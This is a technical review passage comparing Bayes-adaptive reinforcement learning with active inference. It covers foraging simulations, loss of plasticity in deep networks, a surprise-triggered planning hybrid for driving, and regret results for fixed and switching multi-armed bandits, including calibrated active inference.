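VariBAD approximates Bayes-adaptive RL, in which the agent plans over its own beliefs about the environment. The agent's state has two parts, the visible state s and a belief b about the environment's rules. The Bellman equation becomes

V(s, b) = max over a of [r(s, a, b) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′, b′)]

where b′ is the belief after the agent has seen what happened. Because b′ affects the value of the next step, the agent can work out in advance how much reward it would gain by learning something.

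Suppose a player can choose between a familiar machine that pays 60% of the time and an unfamiliar one that pays either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal probability. With one pull left, the familiar machine is better, with 0.6 expected payouts against 0.5. With two pulls left, trying the unfamiliar machine first yields 1.14 expected payouts, against 1.20 for staying with the familiar one. With four pulls left, trying it yields 2.45 against 2.40, because the player has more pulls in which to use the result. The Bayes-adaptive agent therefore explores early and stops when too few pulls remain for the information to make up for the lower immediate payout.

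An active inference agent also values information for its own sake. One pull of the unfamiliar machine gives 0.19 nats of information about which kind of machine it is. If a win is worth 1 nat more than a loss, choosing this machine lowers expected preference by only 0.1 nats, so the agent chooses it even on the last pull. If a win is worth 3 nats more, the reduction is 0.3 nats and the agent chooses the familiar machine.

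*Active inference and artificial reasoning* argues that information-seeking actions cannot come from optimising a value function of states, because the value of information depends on the agent's beliefs. This objection is fair for agents that store one value per visible state, but it does not apply to Bayes-adaptive RL, whose value function takes the belief as an input.

The weaknesses of Bayes-adaptive RL are its dependence on the prior and the amount of computation it needs. An agent that starts out certain that the unfamiliar machine is bad will never try it. Exact planning over beliefs is rarely feasible, so the agent plans only a limited number of steps ahead. Unless it also estimates the value of later steps, it ignores any benefit that information would bring after that point.

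### Foraging through the seasons

The most direct comparison of the two approaches is *Planning to Learn* (Hodson, Bassett and colleagues, 2023), which simulates an animal in a 10 × 10 grid. The animal needs food, water and sleep, and dies if it goes without any one of them for 20 to 25 steps, depending on the resource. Each resource has one location in each of four seasons. At every step the season stays the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moves on to the next. The animal can see the season only from a hill in the middle of the grid.

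All the agents knew how seasons change, but in the main experiment they had to learn where the resources were. They could search new squares, visit the hill, or return to places where they had found something. A trial ended when the animal died or after 100 steps, and agents kept what they had learned for the next trial.

The study compared four agents that all planned by recursive search. The first used sophisticated inference. The second used sophisticated learning, a new extension of sophisticated inference that also simulates how the agent's model of the world would change along each possible path. The third was a Bayes-adaptive RL agent with no explicit reward for gaining information. The fourth was the same agent with an upper confidence bound (UCB) bonus, which rewards going to places it has rarely visited.

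When the agents already knew where everything was, their survival times did not differ significantly over 100 simulations. When they had to learn, the active inference agents did better. Over 30 runs of 120 trials, sophisticated learning survived 7.7 steps longer than sophisticated inference on average and 15.1 steps longer than Bayes-adaptive RL. A larger version of the study from August 2025, *Sophisticated Learning* by Hodson, Bassett and colleagues, used up to 2,000 runs and gave the same ranking, as the average number of steps survived shows:

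| Agent | Locations known (2023) | Locations unknown, 40th trial (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated learning | 77.3 | 40.8 |
| Sophisticated inference | 75.9 | 37.7 |
| Bayes-adaptive RL | 72.6 | 30.3 |
| Bayes-adaptive RL with UCB | 71.3 | 27.6 |

The agents differed mainly in how they used the hill. After finding food, the sophisticated learning agent often went to the hill to check the season, so that it could associate that season with the food's location. The Bayes-adaptive agent ignored the hill while it was still learning, because knowing that it is winter doesn't help an agent that doesn't know where the winter food is. The UCB bonus treated the hill like any other place and made matters worse by sending the agent to empty squares.

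These results show that a reward for information can help, but they do not show that Bayes-adaptive RL undervalues information in principle. The benefit of learning the map came mostly in later trials, and the agents in the larger study planned only nine steps ahead. An ideal Bayes-adaptive agent that planned over all the trials would count that benefit and might well visit the hill. In this study, the information terms in expected free energy made up for a short planning horizon, which is a practical advantage because every real planner has a limited horizon.

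The sophisticated learning agent's search also used later observations to revise its beliefs about earlier steps, which the Bayes-adaptive agent's search did not do. Hodson and colleagues did not test a Bayes-adaptive agent with this ability, so part of the 15-step gap may come from better inference rather than a better objective. However, sophisticated inference also lacked this ability and still beat Bayes-adaptive RL by 7.3 steps.

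The researchers designed the environment to show what sophisticated learning can do, and chose a preference precision that produced moderate exploration. With a precision ten times higher, the active inference agents often ignored the hill and guessed. When the agents in the larger study knew all the locations, Bayes-adaptive RL outperformed sophisticated inference, probably because the sophisticated inference agents made unnecessary visits to the hill. Bayes-adaptive RL was also slightly ahead in the first five trials, when survival depended more on finding something quickly than on learning the map.

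If early bad luck led the sophisticated learning agent to associate a resource with the wrong season, it kept going to the wrong place and often died before it could correct the error. Its counts could then grow in favour of the wrong location. Hodson and colleagues suggest that future agents could reset their beliefs when predictions keep failing, a method much like the restarts in RL.

### Networks that stop learning

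Agents that store values in tables can be slow to adapt, but a constant learning rate keeps them as adaptable after a thousand changes as after one. Deep RL agents use neural networks instead, and these can gradually lose the ability to learn from new data, a problem called loss of plasticity. A network that has lost plasticity may learn a new task worse than a freshly initialised network given the same data, so the problem differs from slowness due to old evidence. It also differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network learns the new task but loses the old one.

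This can happen when units in the network stop responding. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If training pushes such a unit's input below zero for every example, the unit always outputs zero and training no longer adjusts it. Inactive units are not the whole explanation. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown and also points to research on the curvature of the loss landscape, meaning how sharply the network's error changes as its weights change.

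*An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026), which studies adaptation in robots, lists four kinds of remedy: reinitialising underused units, adding new parameters, adjusting the optimiser, and normalising the signals inside the network. Continual Backprop and ReDo, for instance, reset units that contribute little. Resetting the whole network is more drastic, because it restores the network's ability to learn but erases its skill. Reset Deep Ensembles reduce this loss by keeping several networks and resetting one at a time. Many deep RL agents can relearn quickly from stored experience after a reset, but if the environment has changed, some of that experience is out of date.

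Recent experiments suggest that no remedy for plasticity loss works in every setting. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained Soft Actor-Critic agents on three simulated control tasks with varying noise in the observations and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as observation noise increased. Resets worked better alone than with layer normalisation, which keeps the signals in each layer within a standard range. Noise sped up the loss of plasticity on harder tasks but could slow it on easier ones.

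In the hardest noisy settings, the main problem was instead unstable value learning. As in Q-learning, the network's training targets depend on its own estimates of future reward, so its errors can compound. Methods that preserve plasticity are unlikely to fix this.

*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studied Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm that improves its policy in small steps using fresh data. It found that the amount of exploration, meaning the size of the random variation in the agent's actions, also significantly affects how much plasticity the agent loses. Like *AltNet*, the paper notes that researchers have not clearly identified the causal mechanisms, and the problem remains open as of October 2026.

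Benchmarks may exaggerate how much plasticity networks lose in environments that drift. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied abrupt switches between tasks. Blending one task gradually into the next greatly reduced this loss. A designer can blend tasks during training, but an agent in the world cannot make its surroundings change slowly.

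Active inference does not by itself prevent this loss of plasticity. Agents that keep counts in tables cannot lose plasticity this way, whichever objective they use, and deep-learning versions of active inference train networks similar to those in deep RL.

### Planning only when surprised

Planning afresh at every step takes more computation than following a stored policy, but a stored policy is inflexible. In June 2026, Hashash and colleagues proposed a hybrid that adds active inference planning to a Q-learning policy whenever surprise passes a threshold. Like a change detector, the hybrid checks for a mismatch between prediction and observation, but it responds by planning instead of forgetting.

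The researchers tested it on a small driving task with 64 states, which combine four distances to the destination, four speeds, a red or green light, and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. The car could speed up, slow down or hold its speed. During 6,000 training episodes, pedestrians crossed only when the light was red, but in the test a pedestrian crossed when it was green.

The Q-learning car had learned that green means go, so it accelerated and hit the pedestrian. The hybrid started the same way. When the pedestrian appeared, the hybrid's surprise, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose to 0.29, above the threshold of 0.2, so the car stopped and waited. Once the road was clear, surprise fell to 0.19, and the car returned to its usual policy and reached its destination.

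| | Q-learning | Bayesian RL | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward in training | 78.0 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| Average reward in the test | −21.8 | −18.2 | 22.9 |
| Success rate in the test | 3% | 5% | 100% |
| Share of decisions that used planning | 0% | 100% | 63.3% |

The reported efficiency gain of over 36% comes from the last row, since the hybrid planned for 63.3% of its decisions and Bayesian RL planned for all of them. The hybrid used more computation than Q-learning, which does no planning. The gain over Bayesian RL depends on how often surprises occur, and would be much larger on an ordinary drive, where the hybrid would hardly plan at all.

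The success rates are harder to interpret. Bayesian RL also planned with a model, and Hashash and colleagues report that all the methods had the same training data and reward function, including a penalty for hitting pedestrians. They attribute Bayesian RL's failure to its lack of a mechanism that responds to surprise. But the comparison did not include a hybrid that switched to planning for expected reward when surprised, so it cannot show whether active inference was necessary. Seeking information about hidden states probably mattered little, because the researchers simplified the world model so that the car saw the state directly.

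The test also covered only one kind of surprise, a jaywalker, which was a new combination of features the model already represented. The surprise threshold was set by hand and fell between the readings of 0.29 and 0.19, close to both. With a threshold of 0.3, the car would not have started planning when the pedestrian appeared.

After 50 encounters with jaywalkers, the world model's probability of a pedestrian on green had risen from 0.25 to 0.9, and the stored policy's probability of slowing down had risen from 0.3 to 0.92, so the car could handle jaywalkers without planning. Hashash and colleagues did not test what would happen if pedestrians went back to crossing only on red and the car had to unlearn its new habit.

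## Exploration when the best option keeps switching

In the foraging study, an agent's survival depended on how it planned, inferred the season and explored. To study exploration alone, researchers use the multi-armed bandit, a version of the slot-machine game with any number of machines, called arms. Each arm pays 1 with a probability the agent doesn't know and otherwise pays 0. The agent sees only the result of the arm it pulled, and its choice doesn't affect which arms it can pull next or what they pay. It has to divide its pulls between the arm that looks best and arms that might be better.

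Regret is the payoff the agent loses by not always pulling the best arm. Suppose there are ten arms, one paying 60% of the time and the others 50%. Choosing at random loses 0.09 per pull on average, or 900 over 10,000 pulls. Even a good algorithm loses something, because it has to pull the worse arms to learn that they are worse. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that for algorithms that do well on every fixed bandit, regret grows at least with the logarithm of the number of pulls. In this example, the bound after T pulls is roughly 45 × ln T, which is about 410 after 10,000 pulls and 620 after a million.

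### Rules for choosing an arm

Suppose an agent has won 59 of 98 pulls on arm A and one of two pulls on arm B. It starts each arm with one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, so its counts ν are 100 for A and 4 for B, and its estimated payoffs μ are 60/100 = 0.6 and 2/4 = 0.5.

The simplest rule is random exploration, as in the Q-learning agent that moved at random 10% of the time on the frozen lake. This kind of agent is as likely to recheck an arm it has tried a thousand times as one it has tried twice. Because it never stops exploring, it loses at least 0.009 per pull indefinitely in the ten-arm example. By the standard in *Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), a good algorithm's average regret per pull falls to zero.

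Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules, like the bonus in the foraging study, rank arms by an optimistic estimate of their payoff. Bayesian UCB uses a high percentile of the agent's belief about each arm, which rises from the 99th on pull 100 to the 99.9th on pull 1,000. Thompson sampling draws one random value from the belief about each arm and pulls the arm with the highest draw. An optimistic version replaces any draw below the arm's estimated payoff with that estimate, so uncertainty can only raise an arm's score.

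Marković, Stojić and colleagues (2021), in *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits*, derived a comparable rule from expected free energy. Their agent prefers a win to a loss by 2λ nats, where λ is the precision of its preferences. The expected log preference for an arm is then 2λμ, plus a constant that is the same for every arm. One more pull also tells the agent something about the arm's true payoff, and this information gain is approximately 1/(2ν). The agent pulls the arm with the largest

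2λμ + 1/(2ν)

The approximation is slightly generous to arms with low counts. For arm B it gives 0.125 nats, when the exact figure is 0.110. The rules score the two arms as follows:

| Rule | Arm A | Arm B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| Bayesian UCB, 99th percentile | 0.71 | 0.94 | B |
| Thompson sampling | highest draw 65% of the time | highest draw 35% of the time | varies |
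| Active inference, λ = 0.5 | 0.605 | 0.625 | B |
| Active inference, λ = 2 | 2.405 | 2.125 | A |

The active inference agent tries B again when λ is below 0.6, because the information it expects to gain then outweighs the difference in payoff. Above 0.6, it chooses the option with the higher expected payoff. The rule also takes little compute. Marković and colleagues measured about 0.04 milliseconds per choice, compared with 1 to 1.6 milliseconds for Bayesian UCB and optimistic Thompson sampling, though such timings depend on the hardware and the code.

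### Fixed bandits

Marković and colleagues compared these three rules on bandits with 10, 20, 40 or 80 arms, and ran each agent 1,000 times in every condition. Every arm but one gave a reward with probability 0.50, and the best arm's probability was higher by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20. All the agents used the same learning rule, so any difference in their results came from how they chose arms.

In the first set of tests, the best arm never changed. The researchers set λ to 0.1, which gave close to the lowest regret over 10,000 pulls in most conditions. Active inference had lower average regret than the other two algorithms at first, until about the 10,000th pull with ten arms. After that, its regret grew faster than logarithmically and exceeded theirs.

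The average rose because some agents got stuck on a wrong arm. After a million pulls, most runs had found the best arm, but a separate group had lost about as much as if they had chosen at random throughout.

The rule makes such mistakes permanent because an arm's score changes only when the agent pulls it. Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, worked out when the agent gives up on a lesser arm. In the notation used here, it stops once the arm's count reaches

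ν = 1 / (4λ × gap)

With λ = 0.1 and a gap of 0.1, this is 25. But after 25 pulls, the typical error in an estimated payoff is 0.1, as large as the gap, so the agent often can't yet tell which arm is better.

Suppose the 60% arm wins only 11 of its first 28 pulls. A run that bad or worse happens about 2% of the time. The agent then estimates the arm's win rate as 12/30 = 0.4, and the arm scores 0.08 + 0.017 = 0.097. A familiar arm that wins 50% of the time scores at least 0.1, so the agent switches to it. The better arm's score stays at 0.097, and the agent will not return to it unless its estimates for the other arms fall. Bayesian UCB would return eventually, because its increasing percentile raises the score of every neglected arm over time. Thompson sampling always gives the arm some chance of being chosen.

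Even a few such runs account for most of the average regret in the long term. If 2% of agents stay on a 50% arm permanently, they add 0.002 per pull to the average regret, or 2,000 after a million pulls. That is more than three times the theoretical minimum for all exploration.

The problem was worse with fewer arms. Marković and colleagues explain that an agent with few arms finishes exploring sooner, commits sooner, and so spends longer on the wrong arm. They tried lowering λ over time, for example with the logarithm of the number of pulls, and having the agent learn λ, but neither produced logarithmic regret. The difficulty lies in the information term itself, which shrinks faster than the agent's estimation error, as Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) prove in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*.

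### Switching bandits

In the second set of tests, the best arm changed at random moments. The chance of a switch was 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 or 0.04 per pull, so an arm stayed best for an average of 25 to 200 pulls. Every agent knew this chance but received no signal when a switch happened.

The learning rule now had to forget. After each outcome, it estimates the probability γ that a switch has just happened, and moves the counts for every arm that fraction of the way back to their starting values:

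γ = mS / (1 + mS)

Here m is the odds of a switch on any one pull, and S is how many times as likely the outcome would be if the payoffs had just been redrawn as under the current estimate. With a 1% chance of a switch, a loss on a familiar arm with an estimate of 0.6 gives a γ of 1.2%, and a win gives 0.8%. The count for an arm that the agent pulls every time therefore levels off at about 100. If the agent ignores an arm, its estimate drifts back to 0.5 and its count to 2.

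Forgetting undoes the early commitments that hurt active inference on fixed bandits. With λ = 0.5, a familiar arm that pays 60% scores 0.605. The agent returns to an ignored arm once that arm's count drops below about 4.8, because its score is then higher. If the count fell to 2, the ignored arm's information term would be 0.25 and its score would be 0.75.

Forgetting keeps renewing the agent's uncertainty, so the agent needs stronger preferences. With λ = 0.1, it would try to keep the count of every lesser arm at about 20. If the chance of a switch is 1%, each of these counts falls by about 0.18 each time the agent pulls any arm. In a ten-arm bandit, the nine lesser arms together lose about 1.6 per pull, and a pull adds only 1, so the agent would never finish exploring. With λ = 0.5, the nine arms lose about 0.25 in total, so roughly a quarter of the agent's pulls would go to exploration.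 Marković and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for these tests and found that the best value rises with the number of arms, which is consistent with this arithmetic.

With a fixed payoff gap, active inference had the lowest regret per pull in every condition, across all arm counts and switch rates at a gap of 0.1 and all three gaps at 40 arms. Its lead held over longer runs but shrank as the problem got harder. In the hardest cases, there was little to gain. For example, with 80 arms and a switch every 25 pulls, an agent can't try each arm once before the best one changes.

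The researchers then varied the gap by redrawing every arm's payoff probability at random between 0 and 1 at each switch. Active inference's lead grew with more arms and more frequent switches. One likely reason is that several of 80 such arms pay more than 90% of the time, so an agent that quickly settles for a good arm loses little by missing the best one. On the easiest problem, with ten arms and a switch every 200 pulls, Bayesian UCB beat the approximate rule and matched an agent that calculated expected free energy exactly, with λ = 0.25. Marković and colleagues expect active inference to fall further behind with fewer arms and rarer switches, since such problems resemble fixed bandits.

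Bayesian UCB also beat optimistic Thompson sampling on almost all the switching problems. On fixed bandits, Thompson sampling usually overtakes Bayesian UCB only after about 1,000 pulls, and a bandit that switches every 25 to 200 pulls changes well before then.

### Limits of the comparison

Marković and colleagues chose λ by inspecting regret curves from the same kinds of bandit they used for the comparison. The competing algorithms had no equivalent setting to adjust. This favoured active inference, but only moderately, because they used one value of λ for each set of tests rather than a separate value for every condition.

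The larger difficulty is that λ had to be five times larger on switching bandits than on fixed ones. On a fixed bandit with a gap of 0.1, an agent with λ = 0.5 would give up on worse arms when their count reached 5, after only three real pulls. On a switching bandit with ten arms, an agent with λ = 0.1 could keep exploring forever. An agent that doesn't know which kind of bandit it faces can't choose between the two values. The agents also knew the probability of a switch, which a real agent would have to estimate.

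Marković and colleagues described their study as a proof of concept and left out algorithms designed for switching bandits. Their version of Bayesian UCB may have explored too much. By pull 5,000 it used the 99.98th percentile, even if switches came every 100 pulls, when the 99th would be more natural. Sliding-window UCB avoids this. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) explains that the part of its bonus that grows with time stops growing once the number of pulls reaches the window length.

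Better-designed rivals would not necessarily have won, however. Veness, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, built an algorithm called ActivePTW for this problem. It considers many ways of dividing the past into stretches between switches, picks one in proportion to its probability, and applies Thompson sampling to the current stretch. It doesn't need to know how often switches happen. The researchers redrew all the payoffs at each switch, as in the varying-gap tests. The table gives each algorithm's regret as a share of the regret from choosing at random:

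| Arms | Chance of a switch per pull | ActivePTW | Ordinary UCB | Ordinary Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 29% | 75% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 41% | 37% | 91% |
| 50 | 0.01 | 59% | 32% | 89% |
| 2 | 0.001 | 10% | 72% | 87% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 13% | 28% | 66% |
| 50 | 0.001 | 23% | 16% | 56% |

ActivePTW did far better than ordinary UCB with few arms or rare switches. Ordinary UCB did better with ten or more arms and a switch every 100 pulls, which is within the range Marković and colleagues tested. With ten or more arms, it also beat a sliding-window version whose window matched the average time between switches. Leaving out specialist algorithms therefore matters most for the easier problems, where active inference was already weakest. Neither study compared ActivePTW with active inference.

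An agent that has settled on one arm can also miss an improvement in another, which is the problem that DARLING's probing episodes address. Veness and colleagues constructed a hard case with ten arms, in which arm 1 gives a reward 20% of the time and the others 10%. After the switch, arm 1 stays the same, but arm 2 gives a reward 80% of the time. The basic version of ActivePTW did about as badly as ordinary Thompson sampling, while a version that sometimes chose an arm at random did much better. The active inference agents in the switching tests should handle this case, because their counts fade even when nothing surprising happens, but Marković and colleagues did not test it.

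Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that any algorithm with logarithmic regret on fixed bandits must, on some bandits with switches, have regret of at least order T / ln T over T pulls. An algorithm's performance on fixed bandits is therefore a poor guide to its performance when the best option switches.

### Bandits in experiments with people

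The main later extension uses active inference to run experiments. Gautheron and colleagues looked for the trivia questions that best distinguish people with and without a college education. Each question was an arm, and the algorithm chose five for each of 200 participants to answer. The researchers also simulated the experiment 300 times with answers from another 200 people who had answered every question. Active inference identified the best question up to three times as often as a design that asked all the questions equally often. It was competitive with, and sometimes beat, Thompson sampling and exploration sampling, a variant of Thompson sampling designed to find the best option. Its performance depended on the strength of its preferences.

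They then ran simulations with 5, 10 and 30 arms and payoffs drawn at random. When the arms were simple, active inference with a well-chosen preference strength had about the same regret during the experiment as Thompson sampling. When there were many arms, however, it was slower to identify the best one for use afterwards. It beat both of the other methods when an arm's payoff depended on which of two groups the participant belonged to. Gautheron and colleagues attribute this to the information term, which accounts for how much the agent has yet to learn about an arm for that group. The other methods ignored the participant's group when choosing an arm.

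Robotics researchers have also used active inference where the agent has side information about each arm. *Active Inference for Autonomous Decision-Making with Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) simulated a robot choosing sites for scientific study far from Earth. Active inference clearly outperformed other strategies when its preferences favoured reward, but the researchers had to fix those preferences in advance. Wakayama, Candela and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference in Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits for Autonomous Robotic Exploration*, aimed to move from synthetic data to more realistic exploration problems.

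The best arm stayed the same in all of Gautheron and colleagues' tests, so they did not repeat the switching result. They did derive a lower limit on the preference strength, below which the agent spreads its pulls almost evenly for the whole experiment, and an upper limit, above which it hardly explores. For ten arms, 1,000 pulls and payoffs with a standard deviation of 0.22, the weight on payoff (2λ in the rule above) should be between about 0.01 and 0.5, and preferably below 0.22. Calculating these limits requires knowing how long the experiment will last and how much the payoffs vary. An experimenter can set the first and guess the second, but an agent facing unannounced switches knows neither how long the current payoffs will last nor how different the next ones will be.

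## What curiosity costs and gains in theory

On fixed bandits, some active inference agents settled on a wrong arm and never went back to the right one. Experiments can't show whether better tuning would prevent this. Two sets of theorems from 2026 nearly answer this question, and they also identify a situation where curiosity has an advantage.

### Regret guarantees and optimism

A regret guarantee is an upper limit on an agent's regret. The limit's growth rate matters most. If regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes K, the average loss per episode stays constant, whereas if it grows with √K, the average falls towards zero.

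RL theorists usually obtain such guarantees through optimism, the principle behind UCB rules. The agent adds a margin, called a confidence width, to its estimate of each action's value. A width is valid if, with high probability, the estimate plus the width never falls below the true value. The width only has to cover underestimates, because an agent that overrates an action will try it and discover the error, while one that underrates an action may never try it again.

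If the widths are valid, the best action's score never falls below its true value. The agent picks a worse action only when that action's score is at least as high as the best action's. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the worse action's score and its true value, which is at most about twice its width. Each time the agent picks the action, its width narrows. If the width is 1/√n after n visits, the widths over N visits add up to about 2√N, so regret grows at most in proportion to √N.

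### Why raw information gain fails

Kandemir and Çelikok compared active inference with Bayes-UCBVI, an RL algorithm that extends Bayesian UCB to problems with several states. Both agents had the same beliefs about transitions, and their greedy versions differed only in their exploration terms. Unlike the FrozenLake experiment, this comparison therefore isolates the effect of those terms.

Active inference adds the novelty of an action, in nats, multiplied by a weight w that converts nats into reward. (The weight is the inverse of the precision.) The trouble is that information is roughly the square of an error. If a coin lands heads half the time and the agent believes the probability is 0.6, the divergence between the two is about 0.02 nats. If the agent believes it is 0.51, the divergence is 0.0002 nats. Making the error ten times smaller makes the information a hundred times smaller.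 Leaving out constants:

| Visits | Estimation error, 1/√n | Novelty, 1/n | Novelty with w = 10 | Square root of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

A larger weight helps for a while, but novelty eventually falls below the error however large the weight is. Kandemir and Çelikok also proved that no valid width can shrink faster than 1/√n when the next states differ enough in value. For any fixed visit count n, the estimate falls short by at least a constant multiple of 1/√n with probability at least 1/64.

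Their proof that this locks an agent out of the best action uses a tiny problem. A risky action leads to a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. A safe action always leads to a slightly smaller reward than the risky action's average of 0.5. Suppose that w is 1, that the agent's prior adds one imaginary success to the risky action, and that the safe reward is 0.5 − 1/320, or 0.4969. The proof then runs as follows:

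1. The safe action's score never falls below 0.4969, because the exploration term is never negative.
2. After N tries, the risky action's score is at most its observed success rate plus 5/N. Novelty contributes 4/N and the imaginary success contributes 1/N.
3. After 800 tries, this addition is only 0.0063. About a quarter of the time, the risky action has succeeded 390 times or fewer, a rate of at most 0.4875.
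4. Its score is then at most 0.4938, below that of the safe action, so the agent plays safe.
5. Playing safe gives the agent no new evidence about the risky action, whose score stays where it is. The agent never tries it again.

A width of 1/√800, or 0.035, would have kept the agents trying the risky action. Without it, each unlucky agent loses 1/320 per episode forever, or about 3,100 over a million episodes and 31,000 over ten million, so average regret grows linearly. With w = 10, the same argument works after 53,792 tries if the safe reward is only 1/2,624 below 0.5. For any fixed weight, some environment has a gap small enough to lock the agent out of the better action. Kandemir and Çelikok conclude that raw novelty needs a weight that grows at least as fast as √K. They credit AI agents with finding the counterexamples behind their lower bounds.

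A weight of √K would keep the term wide enough, because √K/n is at least 1/√n for every n up to K. But the agent would have to know in advance how long it will act. The logarithmic schedule that Marković and colleagues tried grows far more slowly than √K.

Active inference agents usually choose actions at random in proportion to their scores. This prevents lock-out, but at a fixed precision every action keeps some minimum probability, however much the agent has learned. With two actions, two steps and a precision of 1, the minimum in the theorem is 0.9%. Raising the precision lowers this minimum but also shrinks the information terms relative to reward.

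Whether lock-out is a mistake depends on the standard. A Bayes-optimal agent maximises its average reward over all the environments it considers possible, so it may reasonably give up on an action that is probably worse. *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions* (2012) contrasts this standard with the stricter one of matching the best policy for the actual environment. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng proved in 2009 that an agent with a bonus of order 1/n comes close to the Bayes-optimal policy. Novelty shrinks at the same rate, but Kandemir and Çelikok did not prove the same result for active inference.

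### Taking the square root

The repair relies on Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory that limits how far two beliefs can disagree about an average. If the beliefs differ by D nats and the values of the next states span a range R, their estimates of the average value differ by at most R√(D/2). Novelty is the average of D over the agent's uncertainty, so the square root of novelty, multiplied by R and a logarithmic factor, is a valid width, apart from a small correction that shrinks as 1/n.

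Kandemir and Çelikok call the resulting agent calibrated active inference. It replaces weighted novelty with this width, drops the information gain about hidden states, and always takes the action with the highest score. It no longer needs a precision because the exchange rate between nats and reward adjusts automatically. In the table above, a nat is worth 10 units of reward after 100 visits and 100 units after 10,000. The agent's regret over T steps is of order √T.

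The square root is the right power because smaller and larger powers both do worse. With a smaller power, such as the fourth root, the term shrinks too slowly and the agent explores too much. Regret then grows at least as fast as K^(3/4), which over a million episodes is about 32,000, compared with 1,000 for the square root, again leaving out constants. The logarithmic factor protects against long runs of bad luck. Without it, even the square root can lock an agent out, though in their example this takes 64 failures in a row.

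When the reward function is fixed, calibrated active inference still has a weaker guarantee than the RL baseline, Bayes-UCBVI. Its upper bound on loss is larger by a factor of √Γ, where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow one action. With nine possible next states, the bound is three times as large. Bayes-UCBVI needs to estimate only the average value of what follows, while novelty measures the agent's uncertainty about all nine probabilities, including differences that don't affect that average. Novelty also behaves almost exactly like a count of visits, so the agent could count visits instead. Because these are upper bounds, they do not prove that the calibrated agent loses more.

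### Goals chosen from the agent's own data

Measuring uncertainty about everything becomes useful if the goal depends on what the agent has seen. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 places, all equally likely, and the agent has taken it 10,000 times. Each place has come up about 100 times, with a typical deviation of 10. Someone then looks at the agent's records and sets a goal that gives a reward of 1 at every place that came up fewer than 100 times and 0 elsewhere.

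About 49 places qualify, so the action's true value is about 0.49. But the agent has seen those places only about 45% of the time, because the goal consists of the places where its sample was low. For a set of places chosen beforehand, the standard error would be 0.005, and a width of three standard errors would be ample. Here, adding that width raises the score only to about 0.465. If another action has a certain reward of 0.475, the agent takes that one in every episode, loses 0.015 each time, and collects no evidence that could correct the error.

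Kandemir and Çelikok proved that Bayes-UCBVI locks itself out in this way, with regret almost proportional to K. Each of its widths is specific to one value function, so it is reliable for a goal fixed in advance but not for one chosen after seeing the data. The square root of novelty limits the error for every possible goal at once. In the example, novelty is about 0.0049 nats, so Pinsker's inequality gives a width of about 0.05, which covers the shortfall of 0.04. Calibrated active inference with a uniform prior therefore stays optimistic whatever the goal.

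This matters for agents that set their own goals. An agent that sought out the places it had seen least often would choose this kind of goal without any adversary. Kandemir and Çelikok also mention homeostatic agents, whose target temperature or energy level shifts with their experience. But an ordinary RL algorithm with a bonus based on visit counts incurs no extra regret from changing goals if their sequence is fixed before the agent starts.

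Protecting an agent against every goal increases its regret. Kandemir and Çelikok constructed environments with S states in which an adversary chooses both the goals and the starting states. Leaving out logarithmic factors, any agent there has at least S^(1/4) times as much regret as with a fixed goal, and any agent that ignores past goals has at least √S times as much. With 10,000 states, these factors are 10 and 100. Calibrated active inference ignores past goals, and no other agent that does so can do better in the long run.

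Past goals are informative because an adversary who knows the environment reveals information about it through the goals it chooses. If a dispatcher keeps sending a driver to places the driver underrates, each assignment is evidence that the driver's estimates are too low. An active inference agent cannot learn from its goals in this way, because it treats its preferences as given and its generative model has no variable for where they came from. An agent that does learn from them can reach the smaller factor, but the agent in the proof must know the adversary's strategy.

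The advantage also does not hold over RL in general. RL researchers already had confidence sets that limit the error in all the transition probabilities at once, and had used them against adversarial rewards. Calibrated information gain works like one of these sets. In the comparison with Bayes-UCBVI, the agents differed in both prior and width, and it is still unknown whether calibrated active inference stays optimistic for every goal with Bayes-UCBVI's prior.

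### Curiosity about irrelevant detail

These theorems include a counterpart to the T-maze agent that prefers looking at a coin to reading a useful cue. Standard active inference also values information about the next hidden state. If the agent sees the state exactly, this information equals the entropy of the next state, which is high whenever the next state is random, and more data does not reduce that entropy.

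Suppose that one action leads to a state with a reward of 1 on every step, while another leads to a shuffle among ten equally likely states with a smaller reward. The shuffle has an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.3, nats per step. With a precision of 4, the agent prefers the shuffle even if its reward is only 0.43 per step, although the agent knows all the probabilities and rewards and has nothing left to learn. RL researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the example of a curious agent that keeps watching static. Calibrated active inference avoids the problem by dropping the entropy term.

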